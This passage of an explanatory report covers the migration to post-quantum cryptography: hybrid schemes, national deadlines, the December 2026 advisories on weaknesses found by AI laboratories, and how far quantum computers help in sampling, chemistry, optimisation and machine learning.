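CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 needs only about 2³³ Toffoli gates, so staying with RSA to avoid an attack that needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be a poor choice. The group advises adopters to choose the highest security level each application can support. For ML-KEM this means a public key of 1,568 bytes instead of 800 and a rank of 4 instead of 2, which makes both the old and the new attacks harder.

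Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, advises organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while replacing keys in a hurry is more dangerous than the new algorithm. This is compatible with CIRG's advice, since a higher security level adds little burden to a new system but may require risky changes to an old one.

The group also wants NIST to prioritise standardising more schemes with different foundations, even if they are less efficient, and asks AI companies to publish their failed attacks. If a laboratory reports that its best model spent a month on HQC and found nothing, the result is useful evidence about HQC, provided outsiders know how much effort went into the attempt.

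### What hybrids and diverse designs insure against

A hybrid scheme uses two methods at once. In the combination that many browsers now use, the browser and server run both X25519, an elliptic-curve exchange, and ML-KEM-768, then derive the session key from both results, so an attacker has to break both. X25519 adds only 32 bytes in each direction to the 1,184 bytes that the browser sends for ML-KEM-768 and the 1,088 bytes that the server returns.

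Combining ML-KEM with an elliptic curve protects against a classical break of ML-KEM. If a mathematician or an AI model found such a break in 2027, as Castryck and Decru did for SIKE, the elliptic curve would still protect the traffic from anyone without a quantum computer. The combination also helps if a programming error weakens ML-KEM in some product. ML-KEM would likewise protect the traffic if the elliptic curve failed first, whether because of a quantum computer or a classical weakness like the undisclosed ones announced in December.

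The same hybrid offers no protection against Anthropic's algorithm or any successor to it. Anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run such an attack could also run Shor's algorithm and break the elliptic curve. The hybrid also wouldn't protect traffic recorded today if a classical attack broke ML-KEM in 2030 and a quantum computer broke the elliptic curve in 2040, because the attacker doesn't have to break both halves at the same time. Protecting against these cases requires two post-quantum methods with different foundations, such as ML-KEM and HQC. Together, their smallest versions would need about 3,000 bytes in one direction and 5,200 in the other.

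How much a second method helps depends on how independent the two are. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing within 20 years. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.25%, but if one discovery would defeat both, it stays at 5%. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are a poor pair because an attack on Module-LWE at the parameter sizes they use could expose both encrypted traffic and signing keys. HQC and SLH-DSA do not rely on lattice problems, but a general advance in quantum algorithms or AI-assisted mathematics could weaken several families at about the same time. The PostQuantum account of HAWK mentions new AI-assisted records in the same month against test keys for McEliece, an older code-based scheme.

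Signatures need a further precaution. A device that requires both a valid ML-DSA signature and a valid SLH-DSA signature is safe as long as either scheme holds, but one that accepts either signature is only as safe as the weaker scheme. A device that can check only ML-DSA signatures gets no protection from SLH-DSA until someone can securely update it.

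## How quickly can the world switch?

Popular browsers and large websites can adopt post-quantum key establishment within months, and most British internet traffic already uses it. Signatures will take much longer, because certificates, security hardware and devices in the field all have to change. Under the US, British and European timetables, the most important systems should be ready by about 2030 and most of the rest by 2035. But some systems may have less time than that because of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026.

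### What has to change

An organisation first has to find out where it uses public-key cryptography. NIST's final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), divides the work into network protocols, software libraries, cryptographic hardware, certificate systems and applications. A hospital, for example, might depend on RSA in its website, staff login cards, remote access system and scanners, and the manufacturers may be the only ones who know what the scanners contain. A useful inventory also records how long each secret must be kept and who can change each system.

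Software is usually the easiest part. Once a library supports ML-KEM and the protocol has a standard way to negotiate it, an ordinary update can turn it on. Certificates are harder, because the authorities that issue them and all the programs that check them need the new algorithms. The hardware security modules that hold the authorities' private keys must be updated with new firmware or replaced, and many government buyers require a laboratory to test the result.

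Some equipment cannot be updated, such as a controller that keeps its signature-checking program in read-only memory. Its owner can replace it, put it behind a gateway that handles the encryption, or accept the risk until it wears out. The NSA tells operators to sort such equipment by priority (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

### Why key establishment moves faster than signatures

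Key establishment involves only the two ends of a connection. If both support the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, they use it, and their traffic is immediately safer. If one doesn't, they fall back to the old method and the connection still works. A few companies make most browsers and run much of the infrastructure behind large websites, so they can upgrade a large share of the web on their own.

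With signatures, most of the protection arrives only when devices stop trusting the old kind. Suppose a bank gets a new ML-DSA certificate but keeps its elliptic-curve one for customers with old phones. A forger who can break the curve can present a false elliptic-curve certificate, and even a new phone will accept it if it still trusts that kind. Similarly, Hurst (2026) argues in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that adding a certificate authority's new root key prepares devices for the switch but leaves them exposed until they stop trusting the old one.

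The new signatures are also large. A typical web connection carries about five signatures and two public keys: the server's signature on the exchange, two signatures in the certificate chain, two receipts from certificate logs, and the keys of the site and an intermediate authority. Together these would take up 384 bytes with Ed25519 and 14,724 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA. Google and Cloudflare have been testing a more compact design, in which an authority signs a batch of certificates with one signature and each site uses a short chain of hashes to prove that its certificate is in the batch. For a batch of a million certificates, the chain needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

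### Deployment and cost

Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told journalists in December that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Adoption has grown quickly. Cloudflare reported that nearly 2% of its TLS 1.3 connections used post-quantum key establishment in March 2024, and that more than half of the web traffic from human users did in October 2025. The two measures differ slightly, but not enough to explain the rise.

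Messaging apps also moved early. Signal added post-quantum key establishment in 2023 and Apple's iMessage in 2024, though both initially kept elliptic curves to verify who is at the other end. On the web, post-quantum signatures are still far behind key exchange. Valsorda (2026) writes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the signature scheme ML-DSA is "nowhere near as available" as the hybrid key exchange. The 70% figure therefore measures protection against eavesdroppers, not impostors, and it is weak evidence about factories, internal company networks or equipment that rarely gets updates.

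The best-known cost estimate, published by the White House in July 2024, is that migrating US federal systems between 2025 and 2035 will cost about $7.1 billion, or roughly $650 million a year. This excludes national security systems, which hold classified information or support military and intelligence work. A significant part of the total is for replacing equipment that cannot run the new algorithms. The estimate predates the current deadlines, and finishing sooner could cost more if agencies have to replace equipment before the end of its life.

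### How long earlier changes took

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a symmetric cipher with a 56-bit key, became a US standard in 1977. Critics immediately warned that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. NIST published AES as the replacement in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005, seven years after the machine broke it. Triple DES, a stopgap that applies DES three times, remained acceptable for encrypting federal data until the end of 2023.

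The hash function SHA-1 is a closer precedent, because certificates depended on it. In 2005 Chinese researchers described a way to find two different files with the same SHA-1 hash much faster than by trial and error. Someone who could do this might get an authority to sign a harmless certificate and then move the signature to a malicious one. Certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites in 2016, browsers began rejecting them in early 2017, and researchers produced the first two different files with the same hash that February. NIST plans to end the remaining federal uses by the end of 2030, 25 years after the attack was described.

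Most of that delay came before anyone set a firm date. Google announced in 2014 that Chrome would penalise SHA-1 certificates, and the public web finished the change in under three years. Delay can also do damage. The spying program Flame, discovered in 2012, passed itself off as a Windows update by exploiting MD5, an older hash function that researchers had broken in 2004. The switch to post-quantum cryptography also makes signatures larger, which replacing MD5 and SHA-1 did not.

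A government deadline doesn't guarantee completion either. US agencies had until December 2009 to sign their internet address records with a system called DNSSEC, but Hurst notes that NIST's public scans still find unsigned federal domains.

### Deadlines

Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to move key establishment in their high-value assets and high-impact systems to post-quantum cryptography, and until the end of 2031 to move signatures. They have until 2035 to finish everything else, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Otto reports that the order moved the whole federal deadline to 2030, which conflicts with the 2031 deadline for signatures. The order also requires a pilot migration by the end of 2027, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced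 Cryptographic Attacks*.

NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030, which means that people may still use them but accept a known risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). It will disallow both after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

Britain asks organisations to complete an inventory and plan by 2028, upgrade their highest-priority systems by about 2031 and finish by 2035 (National Technology, *NCSC sets out timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*). In its 2025 roadmap, the EU asks member states to start by the end of 2026, protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and convert as many other systems as feasible by 2035.

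| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | new purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant | from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | their own systems | first half of 2027 |
| Google | its own systems | 2029 |
| US executive order | key establishment in the most important federal systems | end of 2030 |
| Britain | highest-priority systems | end of 2030 |
| EU | high-risk uses | end of 2030 |
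| US executive order | signatures in the most important federal systems | end of 2031 |
| NIST | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated, then disallowed | after 2030, after 2035 |
| Britain and EU | remaining systems, in the EU as far as feasible | 2035 |

The NSA's purchasing rule may matter more than its early date suggests, because suppliers who want government contracts must have products ready, which other customers can then buy. The British and EU dates are guidance for most organisations, although regulators can make them binding.

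China is developing its own standards. In February 2025 a Chinese standards institute invited proposals from around the world for new public-key algorithms, hash functions and symmetric ciphers. China's earlier national competition, which ended in 2020, gave its top public-key prizes to lattice schemes, so its separate standards may still use similar mathematics. But companies that sell both in China and elsewhere may have to support, test and update two sets of algorithms.

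### The warnings of December 2026

In an advisory on 2 December, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. It asked them to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, the EdDSA signature family (which includes Ed25519), old Diffie-Hellman groups and a few other methods. Where post-quantum signatures aren't yet possible, the agency allows RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384 for root keys (Constantin 2026, *Prince*), and 2,048-bit RSA for some older systems.

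The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office published a joint statement. They said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call for a faster migration.

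Many people assumed that the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice papers, published two days earlier. On 3 December Whitehouse told journalists that it referred to a different discovery, which was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The NCSC had learned of it from the US through classified channels. He expected exploitation to remain a national security issue rather than an ordinary criminal one. Britain kept its timetable, but Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional".

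Later that day NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to switch faster. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST also promised a faster schedule for retiring older methods. NIST was therefore already revising the timetable it had published five weeks earlier, in October.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses, which do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies are withholding their methods and bringing their migrations forward by several years. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had since halted the companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for any future work, including a "first look" at findings.

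Nobody with official knowledge has publicly named the affected algorithms or said how much an attack would cost. It is also unknown whether the two companies found the same weakness, whether the NSA already knew of it, and whether another country has found it.

### What the advisory may imply

Valsorda infers that the 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the NSA's list covers them but omits RSA and P-384. The agency also now permits the common hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768, contrary to its earlier recommendations, which suggests that it cares more about switching quickly than about its preferred algorithms.

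Hurst is less confident about what the list implies, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so the same choices would probably have appeared without any new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each broad type, so leaving one out doesn't necessarily mean the agency considers it insecure. These objections weaken the inference from the list, but they don't explain the new tolerance for hybrids. Soghoian also reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense, which includes impractical attacks. Valsorda's reading therefore seems more likely than not, but is unconfirmed.

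The evidence that RSA is affected is weaker. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that RSA was affected, then backed off and told them to follow the NSA's guidance (Shostack, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, 2026). The computer scientist Steven Bellovin interprets the agency's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that the AI models have made no progress on factoring (SMBlog, *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, 2026).

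### Why a mathematical break follows a different clock

The official statements don't specify whether the new attack needs a quantum computer, and Whitehouse declined to answer. The attack almost certainly doesn't need one. Shor's algorithm already breaks RSA and elliptic curves, so a better quantum method would be a significant new threat only if the hardware had also advanced, as Valsorda points out. The NSA also describes the discoveries as a threat "alongside" quantum computing.

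A quantum attack requires a large enough quantum computer, and outsiders can follow at least some of the progress towards building one. An attack that runs on ordinary computers can start as soon as someone knows the method and can pay for the computing time. Others can copy the method, improve it or discover it independently, and there may be no visible sign of this. Forecasts of quantum hardware therefore don't help predict when such an attack will become practical.

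The stopgaps also differ, because a larger curve can delay a classical attack but not one that uses Shor's algorithm. The best published classical attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on a 256-bit curve and about 2¹⁹² on a 384-bit curve. If a hypothetical new method halved both exponents, ten thousand processors, each doing a billion steps per second, could break the smaller curve in three weeks. The larger curve would take them about four billion times as long.

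A classical break would also remove the extra time available for replacing signatures. If ordinary computers can break an elliptic curve, attackers could forge certificates and software updates long before quantum computers pose that threat. Valsorda therefore treats the move to post-quantum signatures as work to do now.

### Haste or a measured pace

The first reason to switch quickly is that past migrations took a long time. Hurst argues that by the time everyone agrees an attack is practical, organisations will wish they had started years earlier. Attacks also tend to improve, and keeping this one secret gives limited protection because AI laboratories in other countries could find it too. A poor equipment purchase now could force an expensive replacement later.

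Soghoian worries more about a panic. He argues that a rushed migration would cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems, though he gives no figures. Britain phased its timetable partly to avoid the security gaps that hurried work can create, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*. Britain still advises most users to take a "measured approach". Bellovin adds that the NSA has to protect secrets for 75 years or more, while few people need to hide their shopping history for that long.

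Bellovin also recalls that in 2005 the NSA urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later, it advised those that hadn't moved not to spend much on doing so, and to prepare for post-quantum methods instead. If Valsorda is right about the 256-bit curves, some organisations that promptly followed the 2005 advice are now worse off than those that stayed with sufficiently long RSA keys.

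How fast organisations should switch depends on the system. Adding ML-KEM alongside an existing key exchange carries little risk, so the case for doing it at once is strong wherever software supports it. Requiring replaceable algorithms in new equipment costs little compared with replacing the equipment later. Changing the keys that authorise software updates needs more care, because a mistake could leave devices unable to accept any update, including one to fix the mistake. Organisations should start that work now but test it thoroughly, unless stronger evidence emerges that someone can forge signatures.

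### Making the next change easier

Crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic method quickly, would help no matter which algorithm fails next. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) presents it as part of the post-quantum migration. In practice, it means that developers keep cryptography in shared libraries instead of spreading it through their programs, and administrators renew certificates automatically. Hurst suggests that buyers ask suppliers to demonstrate how they would change the algorithm a device uses to check its firmware. If the change would require a new circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

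A system that accepts many algorithms may let an attacker steer it towards the weakest. In 2015 researchers showed that they could trick some browsers and servers into using 512-bit RSA keys, a leftover from 1990s US export rules that almost nobody still needed. Such a system therefore needs a reliable way to switch old methods off, and its owners have to practise doing so before an emergency.

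## What could quantum computers do besides break codes?

Quantum computers could enormously speed up a few kinds of calculation, the most promising being simulating molecules and materials. They would do ordinary arithmetic more than a million times slower than a laptop, so they would not make computing faster in general. Quantum processors have beaten supercomputers at tasks chosen to show a quantum advantage, though better classical methods have since matched some of those results. No published experiment has yet solved a practical problem that classical computers could not.

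### The limits of classical computing

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, so each generation of chips ran the same programs more quickly. This stopped around 2005, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Clock speeds have stayed at a few billion cycles per second since. Manufacturers still fit more transistors onto a chip, at rising cost. But most of the gain now comes from doing more operations at once, which helps little when each step of a calculation depends on the one before.

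Physics also limits how little energy a computer can use. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases heat of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H200 chip draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. An operation changes thousands of bits, so the real gap is smaller, but leakage, cooling and the energy used to move data will cause problems long before Landauer's bound does.

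Quantum gates are reversible, so in principle they erase no information. In practice, error correction constantly produces and discards measurement results, and the refrigerators and control electronics use far more energy than the theoretical minimum for erasing that information.

A quantum computer is also very slow at ordinary work. In Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048, adding two 33-bit numbers takes 0.8 milliseconds, so a machine with almost a million qubits would do about 1,250 additions per second in sequence. A single laptop core does billions, so the quantum computer is faster only when its algorithm needs vastly fewer steps.

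### Sampling from random circuits

The first claims of quantum advantage came from random circuit sampling. Each run of a randomly chosen circuit gives a string of 0s and 1s. Some strings are more likely than others, and the task is to produce them with roughly the right probabilities. In 2019 Google performed this task with 53 qubits in 200 seconds and estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years.

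That estimate assumed one particular classical algorithm. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) recount in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* how others soon estimated two and a half days, then cut the actual time to hours and minutes on graphics processors (GPUs). Eventually a team using classical computers produced better samples than Google's in less time than the quantum processor had taken.

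Many researchers stopped following the subject at that point. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026) describes an informal poll in which fewer than half of respondents thought that it had. Hangleiter thinks it has, because the 2019 experiment is the only one in its series that anyone has simulated. Later experiments used up to 83 superconducting qubits or 98 trapped ions, with fewer errors. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent one, which used 78 qubits of a processor available over the cloud and collected a million samples in 22 seconds. Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would need 1,200 years for the same task, even with unlimited memory to hold all 2⁷⁸ amplitudes.

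Most of those samples are noise. Researchers score them with the formula

2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the strings) − 1

which gives about 1 for a perfect machine with n qubits and 0 for random guessing. Sedrakyan and colleagues' machine scored 0.00018, roughly as if one string in 5,600 came from the intended circuit and the rest were random. A classical rival has to match only that low score, but this reduces its work merely in proportion.

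The score is also hard to check. Nobody can compute the ideal probabilities for the largest circuits, so teams extrapolate from smaller or simpler ones. Hangleiter considers this evidence as sound as that in most physics experiments, because different extrapolations agree. That seems reasonable, but Hangleiter himself calls the task "(nearly) useless".

### IBM's claim and its classical challengers

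In July 2026, researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago tried to solve the checking problem in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026). They began with a circuit made only of Clifford gates, whose fidelity can be measured. Fidelity is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how close the machine's state is to the intended one. They used extra qubits to look for errors and discarded every run in which they found one, keeping about one run in 2,600. They then inserted non-Clifford T gates to make the circuit hard to simulate, but only where the gates could not disturb the error checks, so a lower bound on the fidelity carried over to the hard circuit.

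The first version had 70 qubits in a line and 468 T gates. In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) computed the probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37 minutes on 256 GPUs. Their calculation swept along the line from one end to the other instead of following all the qubits forward in time, so the size of the largest table it had to store depended on the number of gate layers. That table had 2³⁵ entries instead of 2⁷⁰.

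IBM's team closed this shortcut by arranging 64 qubits in a ring, with 314 T gates. The new experiment produced 1,389 samples in 870 seconds, with a fidelity of at least 0.349. In November, Qiu and colleagues produced the same number of samples on eight GPUs in 864 seconds, with a fidelity of at least 0.908.

The error checks had made the circuit easier to simulate. They covered its early part so well that only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of 73 layers, and late T gates add little to the classical workload. Qiu and colleagues do not think every checkable circuit must have this weakness, so a better design could still succeed. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* also presents two other claims, by teams from the companies Qedma and Algorithmiq, and links to a public tracker where classical challengers can post results.

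### Google's Quantum Echoes

Google's strongest claim, from October 2025, concerns a quantity closer to real physics. The processor runs a random circuit, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures another qubit. Without the disturbance, the two runs would cancel and the measurement would always give the starting value. But the disturbance spreads through the qubits, and the average result depends sensitively on the circuit. The harder version runs this sequence twice, with an operation on the measured qubit in between.

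The output is a single number, so a second quantum computer can check it. The experiment used 65 qubits and took 2.1 hours, compared with an estimated 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer, according to *Quantum Advantage* (2026). Google's claim to be 13,000 times faster comes from this comparison.

The claim has held up so far. In *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026) tried a classical method that had overturned earlier claims by other groups. With moderate computing resources, the method failed on circuits as small as 23 qubits. But most of this team works at Google, and a failed attempt by an independent group with a strong incentive to succeed would be more convincing.

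A separate Google experiment used echoes to help interpret nuclear magnetic resonance spectra, which chemists use to work out the shapes of molecules. Google said the work clears a path to useful applications within five years, according to Bloomberg's *Google Unveils Quantum Computing Breakthrough on Willow Chip* (2025). So far the work has not produced a circuit that is both useful and too hard for classical computers, because the useful circuits were small and the hard ones were random.

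### Simulating molecules and materials

The behaviour of a molecule depends on how its electrons arrange themselves, and quantum mechanics allows superpositions of all the arrangements. The standard test case is FeMoco, a cluster of seven iron atoms, nine sulphur atoms, and one atom each of molybdenum and carbon. It is the part of the enzyme nitrogenase that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, a conversion that industry can do only at high temperature and pressure.

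A common model of FeMoco has 54 orbitals, each with room for two electrons. There are about 4 × 10³⁰ ways to place 54 electrons in them, with 27 of each spin. A quantum computer can represent all of these arrangements with 108 logical qubits, two per orbital. Adding an orbital roughly quadruples the number of arrangements but needs only two more qubits. If classical computing power doubled every two years, an exact classical calculation could grow by one orbital every four years.

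To find a molecule's lowest energy, the quantum computer first prepares an approximation of the state with that energy, called the ground state. It then simulates how this state changes over time. The amplitudes of a state with a definite energy rotate at a rate proportional to that energy, and a quantum Fourier transform extracts the rate, much as it finds the period in Shor's algorithm. The answer has to be precise because, at room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed tenfold.

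The estimated work needed for quantum chemistry has fallen even faster than for code-breaking. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) compares an early method, which needed 111 logical qubits and about 10¹⁵ T gates for the 54-orbital model, with newer ones that need 1,137 logical qubits but only 3.4 × 10⁸ gates. At 25 microseconds per gate, the early method would take almost 800 years and the newer ones about two and a half hours.

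*Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (2025) estimates that a larger model, with 76 orbitals, would need 4.5 million physical qubits and 8.6 hours, given the same error rate and cycle time as Gidney's machine. That is five times as many qubits as Gidney's machine needs to break RSA-2048, although the estimate does not use his denser storage for idle qubits. By contrast, *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that the 54-orbital model would need 23.6 hours and 6,808 cat qubits, less than a third of the number estimated for RSA-2048. Useful chemistry could therefore come before or after code-breaking, depending on the hardware and the molecule.

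These calculations would take longer on slower hardware. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026) assumes a 100-microsecond cycle for linked ion traps. An 8.6-hour calculation would take five weeks at that speed if nothing else changed. Each calculation also gives only one energy for one arrangement of the atoms, and explaining how a catalyst works requires many such calculations.

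### Is the advantage in chemistry exponential?

The comparison with 4 × 10³⁰ arrangements exaggerates the advantage, because chemists rarely calculate exactly. Their approximate methods leave out arrangements that hardly matter, and the computation required often grows only polynomially with the size of the molecule.

The quantum method also depends on a good starting approximation, because its probability of returning the ground-state energy equals the share of the true ground state in that approximation. If each of FeMoco's eight metal atoms halved this share, the machine would need about 256 runs on average, which would take three months at 8.6 hours each. If the share keeps shrinking like this as molecules grow, the quantum method's running time grows exponentially too. A better starting approximation would help, but a classical method that can find one may already be close to the answer.

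In 2023 Seunghoon Lee, Garnet Chan and colleagues compared quantum and classical methods for a range of molecules and materials. They concluded that there was not yet evidence of an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry, though smaller speedups could still be useful. *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* (2025) called FeMoco a perfect candidate for quantum computing because conventional methods were inadequate. That case weakened in January 2026, when Chan's group reported a classical estimate of the ground-state energy of the 76-orbital FeMoco model, to the accuracy chemists usually want. Other states of the enzyme may be harder to calculate classically.

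*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists factoring and the quantity measured in Quantum Echoes among problems with concrete cases where a quantum computer should outperform a classical one. It places ground-state energies in a less mature group, for which researchers still have to identify such cases.

The argument for using quantum computers is stronger for simulating dynamics, such as how a material responds to a pulse of light. The starting state can be simple and so easy to prepare, but entanglement then grows over time and makes many classical approximations fail. Chemists and materials scientists would probably gain most from quantum computers on these problems and on molecules with many strongly interacting electrons. They would probably continue to use classical computers for the rest.

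### Why quadratic speedups rarely pay

For searching, scheduling and many financial calculations, the best general quantum methods offer only a quadratic speedup like that of Grover's search, with about √N steps instead of N. Suppose a quantum step takes one millisecond and a classical step one nanosecond. The two machines finish together when

√N × 10⁻³ seconds = N × 10⁻⁹ seconds

so √N is 10⁶ and N is 10¹². Both need 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. For any smaller problem, the classical computer is faster.

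But most of these problems can easily be divided among many classical processors. With a million processors instead of one, the classical time falls to N × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Break-even then comes at N = 10²⁴, where the classical and quantum computers both need 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. The quantum computer would be faster only on problems that take it longer than that.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, give a general formula. If the quantum algorithm takes M steps where the classical one takes Mᵈ, the break-even time is

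t_Q × (S × t_Q / t_C)^(1/(d−1))

where t_Q and t_C are the times per quantum and classical step and S is the gain from running classical processors in parallel. With the step times above, it gives:

| Speedup | Break-even against one processor | Against a million processors |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (d = 2) | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| Cubic (d = 3) | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Quartic (d = 4) | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |

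Real step times can be much less favourable. The same team considered simulated annealing, which looks for good solutions by making random changes, on a problem with 512 variables. They estimated that a quantum step would take 440 milliseconds and a classical one 7 nanoseconds. At those speeds, a quantum computer would need 320 days to catch up with one processor core, or 880 years if parallel processing made the classical computation a thousand times faster. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, found that with a quadratic speedup, breaking even would take several months even if each step contained a single arithmetic operation. They concluded that the best candidates for quantum computing are problems with little data and an exponential speedup.

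With a quadratic speedup, the break-even time falls with the square of the step time, so faster quantum hardware makes a large difference. Babbush and colleagues assumed 170 microseconds per Toffoli gate. Gidney's newer design delivers one every 25 microseconds, which would cut the break-even time from 880 years to about 19. That is still too long to be useful, but another hundredfold improvement in gate speed would reduce it to 17 hours.

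### Larger speedups in optimisation

Researchers have since looked for optimisation problems with bigger speedups. One candidate is 8-SAT, in which a solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy many conditions, each involving eight variables. On the hardest random cases, the time a strong classical solver takes grows as 1.25ⁿ, where n is the number of variables, while the time for a quantum method is projected to grow as 1.11ⁿ. Since 1.25 is about 1.11 to the power 2.1, the speedup is slightly better than quadratic. Kammerlander and colleagues cite an estimate that a quantum computer with 74 million physical qubits would match the classical solver's time at 179 variables, when both would take about 15 hours. Real scheduling and design problems have patterns that classical solvers exploit well, so they are less likely than random ones to benefit from the quantum method.

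Decoded quantum interferometry (DQI) offers a much larger speedup on a narrower problem. Each of m points has a list of acceptable values, and the task is to find a polynomial with n adjustable coefficients that takes an acceptable value at as many points as possible. The arithmetic uses remainders modulo a prime. DQI uses interference to make good polynomials likely outcomes. Setting up this interference is the same task as correcting errors in a Reed-Solomon code, the kind used on CDs, and efficient methods for that already exist.

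If each list contains half of all possible values and the method can correct ℓ errors, the expected share of lists hit is

½ + √((ℓ/m) × (1 − ℓ/m))

With ten times as many points as coefficients, the decoder can correct errors at 5% of the points, and the formula gives a hit rate of 72% of the lists. The best known fast classical method hits 55%, because it chooses the coefficients to hit a tenth of the lists for certain and hits half of the others by chance. Kammerlander and colleagues cite an estimate that a classically intractable case would take 5.72 million Toffoli gates, fewer than a tenth of the number needed to break a 256-bit elliptic curve.

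Nobody has proved that a better classical method is impossible, but nobody has proved that for factoring either. *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry* (Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, 2026) proves an advantage for a related problem, but only if the solver has to query a black box to learn which values are acceptable. *Exponential quantum advantages for decoded quantum interferometry in the streaming setting* (Wu and Yang, 2026) proves an advantage in memory for a similar problem whose data arrive as a stream. A quantum computer with very little memory can satisfy 93% of the conditions, while any classical computer needs far more memory to reach even 76%.

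These results answer the objection that quantum computers can offer only small speedups in optimisation. They don't yet give businesses a reason to buy a quantum computer, because DQI depends on algebraic structure that problems such as planning delivery routes and choosing investment portfolios lack. Kammerlander and colleagues therefore suggest starting with problems that quantum computers solve well and then looking for uses, since starting with an important problem and looking for a quantum algorithm to solve it has seldom worked.

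### Machine learning

Claims about quantum machine learning often start from the fact that 30 qubits have about a billion amplitudes, enough to hold a billion numbers. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm, known as HHL, that solves certain systems of linear equations in time that grows only with the logarithm of their size. Machine learning often uses such equations.

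However, the quantum computer must first load the numbers into the amplitudes. Loading a billion arbitrary values takes about a billion operations, or seven hours at 25 microseconds each, and a classical computer could often solve the problem in that time. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) notes that searching classical data has the same problem and would require quantum random-access memory, which nobody has built at a useful size. Reading out the answer is also slow, because each run yields only a small sample of it. HHL keeps its advantage only if a short formula generates the data and the user wants a summary, such as an average.

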